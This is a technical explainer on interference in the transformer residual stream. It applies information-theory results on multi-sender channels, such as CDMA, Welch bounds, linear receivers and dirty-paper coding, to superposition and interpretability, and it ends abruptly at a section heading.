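# Interference in the transformer residual stream, viewed as a shared communication channel

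## What does it mean to call the residual stream a communication channel?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Its length d, the width of the stream, is 768 in GPT-2 small (a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments) and can reach the tens of thousands in large models. Every part of the network that computes something reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. Parts in different layers can affect each other only through the stream.

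In 2021, interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, began describing the residual stream as a communication channel. The term comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, which has long-standing results on how many senders can share a channel and how much they interfere with each other. How far those results apply to transformers is an open question. It matters for AI safety as well as for theory, because detecting a sign of deception inside a model, or removing dangerous knowledge from it, requires picking the relevant signal out of a vector that many other signals share.

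### Reading by projection, writing by addition

A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Let $x_\ell$ be the stream at some position after layer $\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the layer as

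$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell),$$

where the attention block also takes in the streams at earlier positions. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one adds to it, so substituting one layer into the next turns the stream into a plain sum:

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_m(x_{m-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_m(x'_m)\big).$$

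The first term is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token (some models add a second vector for its position). The other terms are the outputs of earlier layers.

Each block is made of smaller components. The simplest is an MLP neuron, which has a read direction r and a write direction w, both vectors with d entries. The neuron computes the dot product r·x, which measures how far the stream extends along r, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It then multiplies w by the result and adds that to the stream.

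An attention head uses four matrices instead of single directions. Two of them determine how much weight each earlier position gets. A third extracts a short vector from each position, and a fourth maps the weighted average of those vectors back to width d, which the head adds to the stream. The short vectors usually have 64 or 128 entries, so a head's output lies in a subspace of at most that many dimensions. In GPT-2 small, that is 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. But a width of 768 has room for only twelve mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

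The channel metaphor comes from that 2021 paper, which used it because the stream "doesn't do any processing itself" and all layers communicate through it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component transmits and receives at its own frequencies. The frequencies are directions in the stream, and they need not line up with its 768 coordinates. If you rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before.

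In most transformers, each component reads a normalised copy of the stream, made by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues noted that the subtraction is a fixed linear operation, which one can fold into the read matrix. The division scales the whole vector by a number that depends on everything in the stream. A component that writes a very large vector therefore shrinks every other component's signal for later readers, even those that read from directions perpendicular to that vector. The formulas below leave this factor out, as most of the literature does.

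### Virtual weights

Because reading and writing are both linear, one can calculate how strongly any earlier component feeds any later one. Suppose the earlier component adds $W a$ to the stream, where $a$ is its internal activation and $W$ its write matrix, and the later component reads $R x$ from the stream $x$. The earlier component contributes $R W a$ to that reading. Elhage and colleagues call the product $RW$ the virtual weights between the two. For a pair of neurons, it is a single number, the dot product of the later neuron's read direction and the earlier neuron's write direction, and it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Distance in layers does not weaken the connection, because a write stays in the stream unless a later component erases it.

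There are far more virtual weights than parameters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 256, then wrote out the virtual weights between its inputs, internal units and outputs. The model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights. Training cannot set the virtual weights one by one, because they are all products of matrices that share the same 256 dimensions.

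Some virtual weights come out wrong as a result. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already used an artificial setting to study such interference weights, which don't help the model and exist because it squeezes too many connections through too few dimensions.

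The damage was small. Other paths through the model outweighed the push toward "utions", and nearly all the weights with the most effect on the output were helpful. When Turner and colleagues deleted the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect, the model's loss rose by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. So crowding leaves visible errors in the weights, but training seems to keep the harmful ones weak. The model is tiny, and it is unknown whether the same proportions hold in a large one.

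### Why bandwidth looked scarce in 2021

If what a layer writes to the stream persists until something removes it, the stream's dimensions behave like memory or bandwidth, and a model can run short of them. Elhage and colleagues argued that this bandwidth should be in very high demand, because far more neurons use the stream than it has dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream, and about 100 times as many will still read from it. In GPT-2 small, a shallower model, 18,432 neurons have written to 768 dimensions by the halfway point. The embedding and unembedding matrices, which connect the stream to the model's vocabulary, seemed to use only a small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of them for the other layers.

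"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" introduced the idea, but it is weak evidence for how present-day models behave because it analysed only models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. The paper lists its lack of progress on neurons as its main weakness, and the bandwidth argument is about neurons. That argument rests on a count and an expectation, without a measured message rate or noise level. A later correction fixed a bug behind the paper's diagram of which heads feed which, and the corrected diagram has more interaction between heads than the original.

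The count could also overstate the demand, since many neurons are inactive on a given token and many could be writing much the same thing. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and found that it uses about a quarter of the stream's width, the same quarter at every depth. Three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream was a fixed linear function of what the layer received, which is closer to maintaining existing content than to sending new messages. These results are hard to reconcile with a full stream, but they don't rule one out, because one dimension can carry more than one message and so the share of the width in use is not a count of messages either.

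### Features, superposition and interference

The usual candidate for a message is a feature: a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", whose value the network stores. In the simplest account, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature has its own direction in the stream, and the amount along that direction is the feature's value. With n features, values $f_j$ and directions $w_j$, the stream is

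$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\, w_j + \xi,$$

where ξ is whatever the features leave out. On any one token most of the values are zero, and k is the number that are not. Features and components are different things. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, and several heads can build one feature between them.

Superposition means that the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap. The overlap can be small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so a network can fit many nearly perpendicular directions into one stream. In a toy network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that a linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. When they added a ReLU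 at the output and made the features sparse, meaning rarely active, the network began to store additional features in overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, add a second condition to the definition: some reader must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without it, any heap of overlapping directions would count. The survey also gives the formula that most of the comparison with communication theory rests on. A component that wants feature i takes the dot product of the stream with some read direction $r_i$, and the result splits into three parts:

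$$r_i\cdot x \;=\; \underbrace{(r_i\cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} \;+\; \underbrace{r_i\cdot \xi}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Interference, or cross-talk, is the part of a component's reading that comes from other features. Only active features contribute to it, which is why sparsity helps so much. If feature directions are random in 768 dimensions and 30 other features are active at the same strength as the one the component is reading, the interference is about a fifth of the signal, whether the model stores a thousand features or a million.

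The formula also allows a reader to use a read direction that differs from the feature's write direction, which can avoid some of the overlaps. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, but only if the vectors are allowed to be long. If their lengths stay close to 1, they have to point nearly the same way.

### Two features in one dimension

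Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of superposition in full. The stream has a single dimension, d = 1, and there are two features, each either 0 or 1, and each active independently with probability p. When active, the first writes +1 and the second writes −1, so $x = f_1 - f_2$. One reader estimates the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). It is compared with the best possible linear reader, which estimates the first feature as $p + x/2$.

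| Active features | Probability | x | ReLU estimates of (f₁, f₂) | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1−p)² | 0 | (0, 0), correct | p |
| first only | p(1−p) | +1 | (1, 0), correct | p + ½ |
| second only | p(1−p) | −1 | (0, 1), correct | p − ½ |
| both | p² | 0 | (0, 0), wrong | p |

The ReLU reader errs only when both features are active. The two writes then cancel, leaving the stream the same as when neither feature is active, so no reader could tell the two cases apart. But the features are rarely active together. The ReLU reader explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01 and approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

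The linear reader explains exactly half the variance, whatever the value of $p$. The variance of $x$ is $2p(1-p)$. Each feature contributes half of it, and a linear reader cannot remove the other feature's half. Making the features rarer reduces the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ReLU avoids this limit because it sets negative values to zero, and the second feature's interference is all negative.

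Sharing the dimension usually reduces the network's error. If the network used the whole dimension for the first feature and always read the second as absent, its expected squared error would be $p$. With sharing, the error is $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below one half, and fifty times smaller at $p = 0.01$.

Whether a component can make this tradeoff depends on how it reads the stream. A neuron applies its nonlinear function right after the dot product, so it can filter out weak interference. An attention head's value matrix has no such nonlinearity, so it passes interference on along with the signal. A probe, which is a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train to read a named property from the stream, behaves like the linear reader in the table. A poor probe score can therefore mean either that the feature is missing or that it is present but shares its dimension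 with other features.

### How much of this is established

The sum over components follows from the architecture of any transformer, while the sum over features is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list both the linear account and superposition among the field's core assumptions that nobody has rigorously proved. In favour of the linear account, linear probes work for a wide range of properties, and adding a single direction to the stream can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. The evidence for superposition in large models is less direct than people often assume. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

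Some features do not fit on one direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. When the researchers averaged the stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Replacing only the stream's component in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Yet a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so an accurate linear probe does not prove that the model stores a quantity along a line.

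Researchers have since found other cases. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a map of the night sky from the residual streams of most of the open models they tested, which all had around 100 billion parameters. The median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving the internal state along such curves for colour and temperature changed the models' answers smoothly, which suggests that the models use the curved shape.

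The split into signal and interference still works when a feature occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction, but counting features becomes harder. Gurnee and colleagues also described the character count with ten features, each active over its own range of counts and each with its own direction. We can treat the character count as one feature that takes up six dimensions or as ten features that overlap in six, and the second description is already a case of superposition. Any result about how many features the stream can hold depends on whether n includes the character count as one feature or ten.

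## What does information theory prove about many senders sharing one channel?

Communications engineers build the senders, so they know how many share a channel, and a message is the string of bits a sender has to deliver. Information theory can therefore give exact limits on how much information a group of senders can get through a channel, and on how much their signals must overlap when there are more senders than dimensions.

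### One sender

A Gaussian channel adds random noise to whatever the sender transmits. The sender transmits a number X, and the receiver gets Y = X + Z, where the noise Z follows a bell curve with variance 1. The sender's power p is the average of X². Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the capacity of this channel is

$$C = \tfrac12 \log_2(1+p)\ \text{bits per use.}$$

Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while making the chance of error approach zero by encoding its messages in longer blocks. A rough geometric argument gives the formula. A block of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, and noise moves that point by a distance of about √m. Nearly all received points lie in a ball of radius √(m(1+p)), which has room for about $(1+p)^{m/2}$ balls of radius √m. If each small ball represents a different message, the block carries (m/2) log₂(1+p) bits.

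A power of 3 gives 1 bit per use, 15 gives 2 bits and 63 gives 3, so at high power each further bit takes about four times as much power. Spreading the same energy over more dimensions often delivers more bits. A sender with total energy E and d dimensions can deliver (d/2) log₂(1 + E/d) bits. For E = 10, that is 1.7 bits in one dimension, 5 bits in ten and 6.9 bits in a hundred. The total never passes about 7.2 bits, because the signal in each dimension becomes weak compared with the noise as dimensions are added.

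### Several senders, one receiver

In a multiple-access channel, many senders transmit to one receiver that has to recover every message. Phones transmitting to the same base station are the usual example. The capacity of such a channel is a region, the set of all combinations of rates that the senders can sustain together. A single number can't describe it because one sender can often transmit faster if another slows down. Ahlswede and Liao worked out this region for two senders in 1971, according to the history in Rini (2012), *On the Capacity of a General Multiple-Access Channel*.

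For two senders with powers p₁ and p₂ in one dimension, the region consists of all rates that satisfy

$$R_1 \le \tfrac12\log_2(1+p_1),\qquad R_2 \le \tfrac12\log_2(1+p_2),\qquad R_1+R_2 \le \tfrac12\log_2(1+p_1+p_2).$$

The first two limits would apply even if the other sender sent nothing. The third is the limit for a single sender with their combined power. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, each sender can reach 0.5 bits, but their rates can add up to only 0.79 bits.

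To achieve that total, the receiver can decode sender 1 first and treat sender 2 as extra noise. Sender 1 then has a signal of power 1 against noise of power 2, which allows 0.29 bits. After decoding the message, the receiver can reconstruct sender 1's signal exactly and subtract it. Only the background noise remains, so sender 2 gets its full 0.5 bits. Reversing the order swaps the two rates.

The senders could also take turns. If each transmits half the time at double power, the total is again 0.79 bits. So in one dimension, overlapping signals achieve no higher total rate than taking turns, provided each sender's share of the time is proportional to its power.

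The sum capacity is the highest total rate the senders can achieve. For n senders of power 1 in one dimension, it is ½ log₂(1 + n). Going from 3 senders to 15 raises the total from 1 bit to 2 but lowers each sender's equal share from 0.33 bits to 0.13.

### Giving each sender a direction

Code-division multiple access, or CDMA, is the method that third-generation mobile networks used to let many phones transmit at once. Each sender i has a signature $s_i$, a fixed list of d numbers with length 1. To send a number $X_i$, it transmits $X_i$ times each entry of the signature in d successive time slots. The signals add up in the air, and the receiver gets the vector

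$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i X_i + Z,$$

where Z is independent noise of variance 1 in each of the d dimensions. The system is overloaded when n is larger than d, so that the signatures cannot all be perpendicular.

Let $p_i$ be sender i's power per dimension, so that $X_i^2$ averages $d\,p_i$. Sundaresan and Padakandla, in *The Size of Optimal Sequence Sets for Synchronous CDMA Systems*, give the capacity region for this model. For every group J of senders, the rates in bits per dimension must satisfy

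$$\sum_{i\in J} r_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{2d}\log_2\det\Big(I + d\sum_{i\in J} p_i\, s_i s_i^{\mathsf T}\Big).$$

The matrix in brackets describes how signal and noise energy spread over the space when only the senders in J transmit. Its eigenvalues are the energies along d perpendicular axes, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of their logarithms.

A ceiling on the total follows in two steps. The eigenvalues add up to the matrix's trace, which is d(1 + p_tot) whatever the signatures are, where p_tot is the sum of all the $p_i$. And for a fixed sum, the sum of logarithms is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The total rate therefore cannot exceed

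$$\tfrac12 \log_2(1+p_{\text{tot}})$$

bits per dimension, and it reaches this ceiling only if the signatures spread the energy evenly in every direction.

### How much the directions must overlap

Lloyd Welch published the basic limit on overlap in 1974. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive it from the Gram matrix G, the n-by-n table of all dot products $s_i\cdot s_j$:

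1. Each diagonal entry of G is 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n.
2. The signatures lie in d dimensions, so at most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squared entries of G add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. If at most d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of that total. The overlaps between different senders must supply the rest:

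$$\sum_{i\ne j}(s_i\cdot s_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{d}-n \;=\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

There are n(n−1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average. This gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|s_i\cdot s_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

A set of directions meets the limit on total overlap exactly when the d nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. Such a set, called a tight frame, spreads energy evenly, so it also reaches the maximum total rate if the senders have equal power. The squared overlaps between any one sender and all the others then add up to n/d − 1, so every sender receives the same total interference.

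Choosing directions carefully reduces interference only slightly when senders far outnumber dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so with n senders, each sender's squared overlaps with the others add up to about n/d. The best choice of directions reduces this sum by 1. That halves the interference, from about 2 to 1, when there are twice as many senders as dimensions, but only lowers it from about 100 to 99 when there are a hundred times as many.

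The bound on the largest overlap is harder to meet because every pair must overlap by the same amount. Datta and colleagues note that at most d² directions can do this, even with complex entries. For larger sets, Welch's higher-order bounds are stricter. With 100 directions in two dimensions, the formula above gives a largest overlap of at least 0.70, and the tenth-order bound raises that minimum to 0.88. If the 100 directions are real and evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours overlap by 0.9995. The basic bound can therefore be far below the actual largest overlap, even when the bound on total overlap is met exactly.

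### Senders with unequal power

If one sender is much stronger than the rest, the combined energy cannot be even in every direction, because all of that sender's energy lies along one line. Viswanath and Anantharam (1999) solved the general case in *Optimal sequences and sum capacity of synchronous CDMA systems*. The best allocation gives each oversized sender its own dimension, perpendicular to every other sender, and spreads the combined energy of the remaining senders evenly across the other dimensions.

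Yun and Cho (2012), in *Sum-Rate Optimal Multi-Code CDMA Systems*, explain which senders count as oversized by comparing CDMA with a system that divides up radio frequencies. If senders could take any amount of bandwidth, the best division would be proportional to power. In d dimensions, sender i's share would be $d\,p_i/p_{\text{tot}}$. But a CDMA sender with a single signature can use at most one dimension. To find the oversized users, one works down from the strongest sender:

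1. Compute every sender's proportional share of the available dimensions.
2. If the strongest sender's share is more than one dimension, give it exactly one, remove it from the list and return to step 1 with the dimensions that are left.
3. Otherwise, give all the remaining senders their shares and stop.

Senders removed in step 2 are oversized. The level of noise makes no difference to who they are. If there are L of them, with the strongest senders numbered first, the highest total rate in an overloaded system is

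$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2(1+d\,p_i)\;+\;\frac{d-L}{2d}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{d}{d-L}\sum_{i>L}p_i\Big).$$

With no oversized users, this reduces to the ceiling, ½ log₂(1 + p_tot).

An oversized user reduces the system's capacity because its own dimension carries more energy than the others. This loss occurs because each sender is limited to one signature. Yun and Cho proved that it disappears if strong senders can split their data over enough signatures.

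### Three senders in two dimensions

When three senders, each with power 1, share two dimensions, each one's proportional share is two thirds of a dimension, so none is oversized. Directions 120 degrees apart spread the energy evenly and give every pair an overlap of magnitude ½, which equals the Welch bound for n = 3 and d = 2. The total rate is ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit per dimension.

If C stops sending, A and B can use directions at right angles, but their total is only 0.79 bits per dimension. The plane carries more with all three senders because C adds its own power. Part of that gain goes to C, and A and B each have a lower rate than they could have without C.

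If A's power rises to 4, its proportional share would be 2 × 4/6 = 1.33 dimensions, so A is oversized. A gets one axis to itself, and B and C both transmit along the other.

| Powers of A, B, C | Directions | Total rate (bits per dimension) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 120° apart | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | A and B still 120° apart | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1, 1, 0 | A and B at right angles | 0.79 | 0.79 |
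| 4, 1, 1 | 120° apart | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 4, 1, 1 | A alone on one axis, B and C on the other | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 4, 1, 1 | A splits its data over both axes | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Leaving the directions at 120 degrees lowers the total rate by only about 3% compared with the best arrangement for one signature each. Because of the logarithm, moderately uneven energy reduces the total rate only slightly, so a system can have a nearly optimal total rate even when its directions are clearly not optimal.

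B and C can even share a line, because the receiver can tell them apart by their error-correcting codes instead of their directions. Sundaresan and Padakandla proved that 2d − 1 distinct signatures are enough to reach the highest total rate, however many senders there are. In a plane, for example, three directions are enough for a million senders. If up to d − 1 senders may transmit in more than one dimension, d perpendicular signatures are enough. A high total rate therefore requires a receiver that can decode overlapping codes, but not a separate direction for each sender.

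### What simpler receivers can do

The best possible receiver decodes all the senders jointly, which takes a lot of computation. A linear receiver only takes a dot product. To estimate what sender i transmitted, it computes $c_i\cdot Y$ for some read direction $c_i$. Its quality is the signal-to-interference ratio (SIR), the power of the wanted signal in that reading divided by the power of everything else, noise included. Tse and Hanly (1999), in *Linear Multiuser Receivers*, compared three ways of choosing the read direction:

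- The matched filter uses the sender's own signature, $c_i = s_i$, and ignores where the other senders are.
- The decorrelator uses the part of $s_i$ that is perpendicular to every other signature. It removes all interference, but it also removes some of the signal.
- The minimum mean-square error (MMSE) receiver weighs interference against noise and gets the highest SIR of any linear receiver. Its read direction is $c_i = M_i^{-1}s_i$, where the matrix $M_i$ describes how noise and the other senders' signals spread over the space.

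Suppose every sender needs an SIR of at least b. If the signatures are random and d is large, the SIR is close to a predictable value. Tse and Hanly used this to assign each sender an effective bandwidth, the number of dimensions it uses. Given enough power, all the senders can meet their targets if their effective bandwidths total less than d. The effective bandwidth is b for the matched filter, 1 for the decorrelator and b/(1+b) for the MMSE receiver.

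The matched-filter value follows from the overlap calculation above. Each other sender contributes 1/d of its power to the reading, so when n senders have equal and high power, each has an SIR of about d/n. This is at least b only if n·b is at most d.

For the MMSE receiver, Tse, in *Multiuser Receivers, Random Matrices and Free Probability*, gives the interference from each sender as a formula that depends on the SIR itself. When the wanted signal has power 1, a sender of power p contributes p/(1 + pb), divided by d, where the matched filter would let through p/d. For n senders of equal and high power, the formula leads to b = (d/n)(1 + b), and so to n/d = 1 + 1/b. *Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (2007) has the same three limits, written as the number of senders per dimension:

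| Target SIR (b) | Matched filter | Decorrelator | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The MMSE receiver, which is the best linear receiver, always fits exactly one more sender per dimension than the matched filter. The matched filter does almost as well when a weak signal is good enough, and avoiding interference entirely would then waste most of the available space. If each reading has to be accurate, the matched filter needs ten dimensions per sender, and the decorrelator is close to optimal.

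These limits are asymptotic, but they are good approximations at moderate sizes. In a simulation with 80 senders in 128 dimensions, Tse and Hanly found that the MMSE receiver's SIR varied by about 1 decibel, or roughly 25%, around the predicted value.

The MMSE receiver's advantage over the matched filter depends on the signatures being random. Viswanath, Anantharam and Tse (1999), in *Optimal sequences power control and user capacity*, showed that the two receivers are the same when signatures and powers are optimal. For senders of equal power, the optimal signatures form a tight frame, which spreads the interference evenly in all directions, so tilting the read direction away from one sender only moves it towards others. Both receivers therefore support 1 + 1/b senders per dimension. The matched filter supports one more sender per dimension than it does with random signatures because the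 total overlap is lower by 1.

Very unequal powers hurt the matched filter most. Engineers call this the near-far problem, because a phone close to the base station can drown out a distant one. If the wanted signal has power 1 and the target SIR is 4, another sender of power 100 counts as 100 for the matched filter but only as 0.25 for the MMSE receiver, which turns its read direction almost perpendicular to the stronger signal.

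As power grows, the sum capacity outgrows the total rate that any linear receiver can achieve. With two equal senders per dimension, even the MMSE receiver cannot give every sender an SIR above 1, because raising everyone's power also raises the interference. Each sender then gets at most half a bit per symbol, for a total of 1 bit per dimension. The sum capacity grows without limit, reaching 2 bits per dimension at a total power of 15 and 4 bits at 255.

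### Successive cancellation

Successive cancellation decodes one sender, subtracts its signal and moves on to the next. It works for any number of senders. With an MMSE receiver at each step, it reaches every corner of the capacity region, and each corner corresponds to one decoding order.

In the example with A, B and C at equal power and 120 degrees apart, a linear receiver on its own gets an SIR of 1 for each sender. That is half a bit each, or 0.75 bits per dimension. (The decorrelator gets nothing at all, because B and C between them fill the plane and leave no direction perpendicular to both.) With successive cancellation:

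1. The receiver decodes A with an SIR of 1, which allows 0.50 bits, and subtracts A's signal.
2. Only C now interferes with B. The matched filter would give B an SIR of 1.33, the decorrelator 1.50 and the MMSE receiver 1.67. The last of these allows 0.71 bits. The receiver subtracts B's signal as well.
3. C has no interference left. Its SIR is 2, which allows 0.79 bits.

The total is 2 bits over two dimensions, which equals the sum capacity of 1 bit per dimension. The order determines which sender gets the higher rate but does not change the total.

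Subtraction removes a sender's interference only if the receiver has decoded that sender's message correctly. If the receiver makes a mistake, it subtracts the wrong signal and adds interference for every sender it decodes afterward. Senders make such mistakes very rare by coding over long blocks at low enough rates. The receiver also has to know each sender's code. If it instead subtracts a noisy estimate of $X_i$ made from a single symbol, part of the interference remains.

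### When each receiver needs only one message

In an interference channel, several sender-receiver pairs share the same medium, and each receiver needs only its own sender's message. Two Wi-Fi networks in neighbouring flats are an example. The simplest case has two pairs with equal power p:

$$Y_1 = X_1 + hX_2 + Z_1,\qquad Y_2 = X_2 + hX_1 + Z_2,$$

where h measures how strongly each sender reaches the wrong receiver. The best strategy depends on h. Take p = 10, at which each pair could send 1.73 bits if it were alone.

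When interference is weak enough, receivers achieve the highest total rate by treating it as noise. Shang, Kramer and Chen, along with two other groups, proved in 2009 that this holds whenever h(1 + h²p) is at most ½. At h = 0.2, the condition is met, and each sender-receiver pair gets 1.51 bits.

Very strong interference does no harm, because the receiver can decode it first and subtract it. Receiver 1 decodes sender 2's message while treating its own sender's signal as noise, which is possible at sender 2's full rate if h² is at least 1 + p. Each pair then gets the full 1.73 bits it would get alone. Rini traces this result to Carleial and Sato. Sridharan and colleagues showed that with many equal pairs and suitably structured codes, a receiver can decode the sum of the interfering signals and subtract that, without decoding each message separately.

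Interference about as strong as the wanted signal is much worse. At h = 1, each pair gets only 1.10 bits, the same as if the pairs took turns. For intermediate strengths, a sender can split its message into two parts. Both receivers decode the first part, and the second is weak enough for the unintended receiver to treat as noise. Etkin, Tse and Wang proved in 2008 that a simple version of this scheme comes within one bit per second per hertz of the capacity for two pairs.

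### Interference alignment

When many sender-receiver pairs take turns, each gets only a small share of the channel. In 2008, Cadambe and Jafar proved that when power is high and the channel varies over time or frequency, every pair can communicate at about half the rate it would have alone, no matter how many pairs there are.

Interference alignment makes the unwanted signals overlap at each receiver. A receiver needs only its own message, so it does not have to tell the unwanted signals apart. If they all fall in the same half of the signal space, the other half is free for the wanted signal.

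When three sender-receiver pairs share three uses of the channel, each receiver gets a three-dimensional vector. Taking turns would deliver three symbols in total. With alignment, the pairs can deliver four, two from sender 1 and one each from senders 2 and 3. At receiver 1, the signals from senders 2 and 3 arrive along the same line, which leaves two dimensions for sender 1's symbols. At receiver 2, sender 3's signal falls inside the plane that sender 1's symbols already occupy, which leaves one dimension for sender 2's symbol. The same happens at receiver 3 with sender 2's signal. In 2m + 1 uses, the pairs can deliver 3m + 1 symbols, so the rate approaches 1.5 symbols per use as m grows.

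This works only because the channel changes each signal differently on the way to each receiver. If every receiver got the same vector, two signals that lined up at receiver 1 would also line up at receiver 2, where one of them is the wanted message. The senders must also know all the channels accurately in advance, and the guarantee of half the rate applies at high power. With more than three pairs, the original construction needs extremely long blocks to approach that rate.

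### Writing on dirty paper

In all the methods so far, the sender doesn't know the particular interference its message will meet. In 1983, Max Costa modeled a channel where the sender knows the interference in advance but the receiver does not. The receiver gets Y = X + S + Z, where S is that interference. He compared this to writing on dirty paper, where the writer can see the dirt but the reader can't tell it from ink.

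The sender could transmit the message minus the interference S, but if S is large, the subtraction would use up all its power. Without noise, a better method is to wrap values around. Suppose the message is a number u between −½ and ½, and the receiver subtracts the nearest whole number from what it receives. To send u = 0.2 when S = 7.3, full cancellation would require transmitting −7.1. With wrapping, the sender transmits −0.1 instead, which differs from −7.1 by a whole number. The receiver gets 7.2, subtracts 7 and recovers 0.2. However large S is, the transmitted number stays between −½ and ½.

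Costa proved that even with noise, the loss can be zero. The capacity is ½ log₂(1 + p), the same as if S were absent. The sender chooses a codeword U for its message and transmits X = U − αS, with α = p/(1+p). It picks U from a set that contains many codewords for each message, so that it can find one for which X is small and unrelated to S. The receiver looks for U. The rate this allows depends on how uncertain U is given S, compared with how uncertain it is given Y:

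$$R = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U\mid S)}{\mathrm{Var}(U\mid Y)}.$$

Given S, the only uncertainty in U comes from X, so the numerator is p. Given Y, the receiver's best estimate of U is αY. Its error is

$$U-\alpha Y = (1-\alpha)X-\alpha Z.$$

The interference S cancels out of this expression. The variance of the error is (1−α)²p + α², which simplifies to p/(1+p). The ratio is therefore 1 + p, and the rate equals the capacity of the channel without interference.

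A base station that transmits to many phones is in the position Costa described because it produces all the signals itself. It can encode the messages one after another, treating the signals it has already chosen as known interference for the next. *MIMO IV*, a textbook chapter on multi-user communication, calls a precoding strategy of this kind the "transmit dual" of successive cancellation, with the sender handling the interference instead of the receiver.

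Costa's result requires the sender to know S for the whole block before it starts transmitting. Wrapping one number at a time needs only the current value of S, but at high power it falls about a quarter of a bit short of capacity.

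## Which results carry over to the residual stream, and what do they predict?

The formula for the residual stream, $x=\sum_j f_j w_j+\xi$, has the same form as that for a CDMA channel, $Y=\sum_i s_i X_i+Z$, so results about geometry carry over unchanged. For example, the Welch bound holds for any n unit vectors in d dimensions, whatever they represent. Results about communication rates also depend on the noise, which receiver needs which message, and what information each sender has about the others. A transformer differs from a radio network in all three respects.

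| Communication system | Residual stream | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Component or feature | Several components can write the same feature |
| Signature | Write direction | Training sets it, and a head has many instead of one |
| Power | Average squared size of a write | Only its share of the total matters |
| Receiver | Later component | There are thousands, with different needs |
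| Noise | Rounding and unmodelled content | Neither behaves like thermal noise |
| Block of channel uses | The d entries of one vector | The model sends each message once |

An MLP neuron is the closest match to a CDMA sender, because each sends one number along one fixed direction. An attention head is more like a sender with 64 or 128 signatures. It is often more natural to treat features as the senders, because later components depend on features. But researchers have to estimate feature directions, whereas they can read a neuron's write direction directly from the weights.

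### Noise and power

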